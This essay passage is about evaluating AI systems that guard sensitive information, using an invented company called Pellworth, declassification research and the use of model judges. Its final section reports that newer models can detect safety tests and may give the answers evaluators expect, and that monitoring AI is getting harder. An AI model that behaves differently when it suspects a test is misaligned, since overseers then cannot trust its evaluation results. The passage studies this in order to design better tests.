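The invented guide specifies what Pellworth wants to hide, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular set reveals it. Experts often disagree about such questions.

McDonald and colleagues report an earlier study in which two expert reviewers judged whether each of 150 government documents was sensitive. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. A similar measure for four experts and 50 documents was 0.44. If each reviewer marked 16 per cent of documents as sensitive, which was the share in a later collection, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that they agreed on about 88 per cent of all documents, but that when one marked a document as sensitive, the other agreed only about 62 per cent of the time.

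American classifiers have a mixed record too. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, examined 1,353 records that agencies had removed from public access at the National Archives. Its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) found that 64 per cent clearly should have been secret, 24 per cent clearly shouldn't, and 12 per cent were questionable. The share that clearly should have been secret ranged from 50 to 98 per cent, depending on which review had removed the records.

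The ISOO director's conclusion that trained classifiers with up-to-date guides "got it clearly right only 64% of the time" is too harsh a measure of their judgement, because the auditors sampled only withdrawn records. The figure therefore measures how often a decision to withdraw a record was right, not how often classifiers were right overall. The CIA had also withdrawn some unclassified records to disguise which ones mattered.

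For the Pellworth test, several people should label each set without knowing what its writer intended. If they disagree, the writer can fix the set or the guide. It's better to keep disputed sets in a separate group and compare the assistant with the range of human answers, because deleting them would make the test easier than real work.

### Learning from past declassification

Past government decisions provide far more examples than any tester could write. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) used nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s to study which kinds officials had classified. Their best model, according to McDonald and colleagues, scored 0.92 out of 1 at separating unclassified cables from confidential and secret ones, on a measure that combines the share of classified cables the model found with the share of cables it flagged that were in fact classified.

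The State Department later used a similar method. It trained a model on human decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on more than 78,000 cables from 1997. GovExec (2023) reported about 96 per cent agreement with human reviewers. By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number that people had to read by 80 per cent, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024).

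Agreement of 96 per cent is less impressive if nearly every cable is harmless. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024) show in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* that the department eventually declassified 98 per cent of its 1998 cables. A program that released every cable would have agreed with 98 per cent of those decisions without protecting any of the sensitive cables.

Separate figures for each kind of decision are more useful. In a second quality check, people agreed with 99.5 per cent of the model's sampled decisions to release a cable, but with only 58.1 per cent of its decisions to withhold one. Some of the reviewers' "right answers" were wrong, which Stehle and colleagues blame on misread guidance. They say that clearer instructions fixed the problem. The department sensibly sent uncertain cables to people and had them check every decision to withhold one.

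The American Historical Association points out that the algorithm doesn't understand the information it sorts. It learns which cables resemble those that officials protected before, so it can also learn the officials' mistakes. It scores one cable at a time, so even excellent results wouldn't show that it could recognise when two cables that are harmless separately reveal a secret together.

Language models don't need training on past decisions, but they make many mistakes too. Larooij and Graus asked them to find sentences that revealed officials' internal deliberations, which American agencies may withhold. The best version of a small model found 80 per cent of these sentences, but only 54 per cent of the sentences it flagged did reveal deliberations. Larooij and Graus care more about missed sentences than false alarms, which is reasonable when an official will check every redaction before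 release. An assistant that interrupts people while they work has to give false alarms more weight.

### When a model marks its own work

Developers often use a language model to judge test answers because human judging is slow and expensive. This is riskiest when they use one model for several jobs, as Gurung and colleagues did with StepFun.

Suppose that model fails to identify a firing temperature as valuable. It leaves 840 °C off the list of secrets, so nobody trains the assistant to protect it. As the adversary, the model misses the temperature in the assistant's searches, and as the judge it reports no leak. The assistant gets a perfect score because the same error affects every stage. Switching to a different adversary and judge at the end doesn't fix this, because the temperature is still missing from the list.

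Different models can make the same mistakes, so people need to check the results too. Qiao and colleagues used two models to write their cases and a third to judge them, though one of the two writing models also reviewed the judge's decisions. People then checked 30 per cent of the cases. They agreed with the models 94 per cent of the time on whether a case was valid, and 90.3 per cent of the time on whether an answer completed the task or leaked. This agreement is high enough to show that most models leak a lot, but not to rank two models that differ by a couple of percentage points.

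An answer key makes the judge's job much easier. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and asked three models whether a review had found each one. The models' verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The judges only had to compare the review with a record of the planted error. Similarly, a judge in the Pellworth test could check whether a warning connects the temperature to the coating, without deciding whether that connection is sensitive. The models could still all make the same mistake, but a person with the key can catch it quickly.

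### When the assistant suspects a test

Even a well-marked test may not predict what the assistant does in ordinary use. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI's newer models can often detect tests and may then give the answers evaluators expect. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

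Pellworth would be easy to recognise as a test because it has no website or customers, and its engineers mention the right clues within a few messages. An assistant that suspects a privacy test might look for leaks it would normally ignore, which would make its score too high. Its score could also be too low if it takes less care because an invented company can't lose anything. Matched sets don't solve this, because an unusually attentive assistant will do better on the harmless sets as well as the revealing ones.

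Testers can make Pellworth more convincing by giving it a website, invoices with consistent dates and hundreds of dull requests. They should also compare the results with ordinary use. With its employees' agreement, a company could add a few invented projects to their real work over several months and count how many revealing combinations the assistant notices. If the assistant catches 90 per cent in the laboratory but only half during real work, the company should plan for the lower rate.
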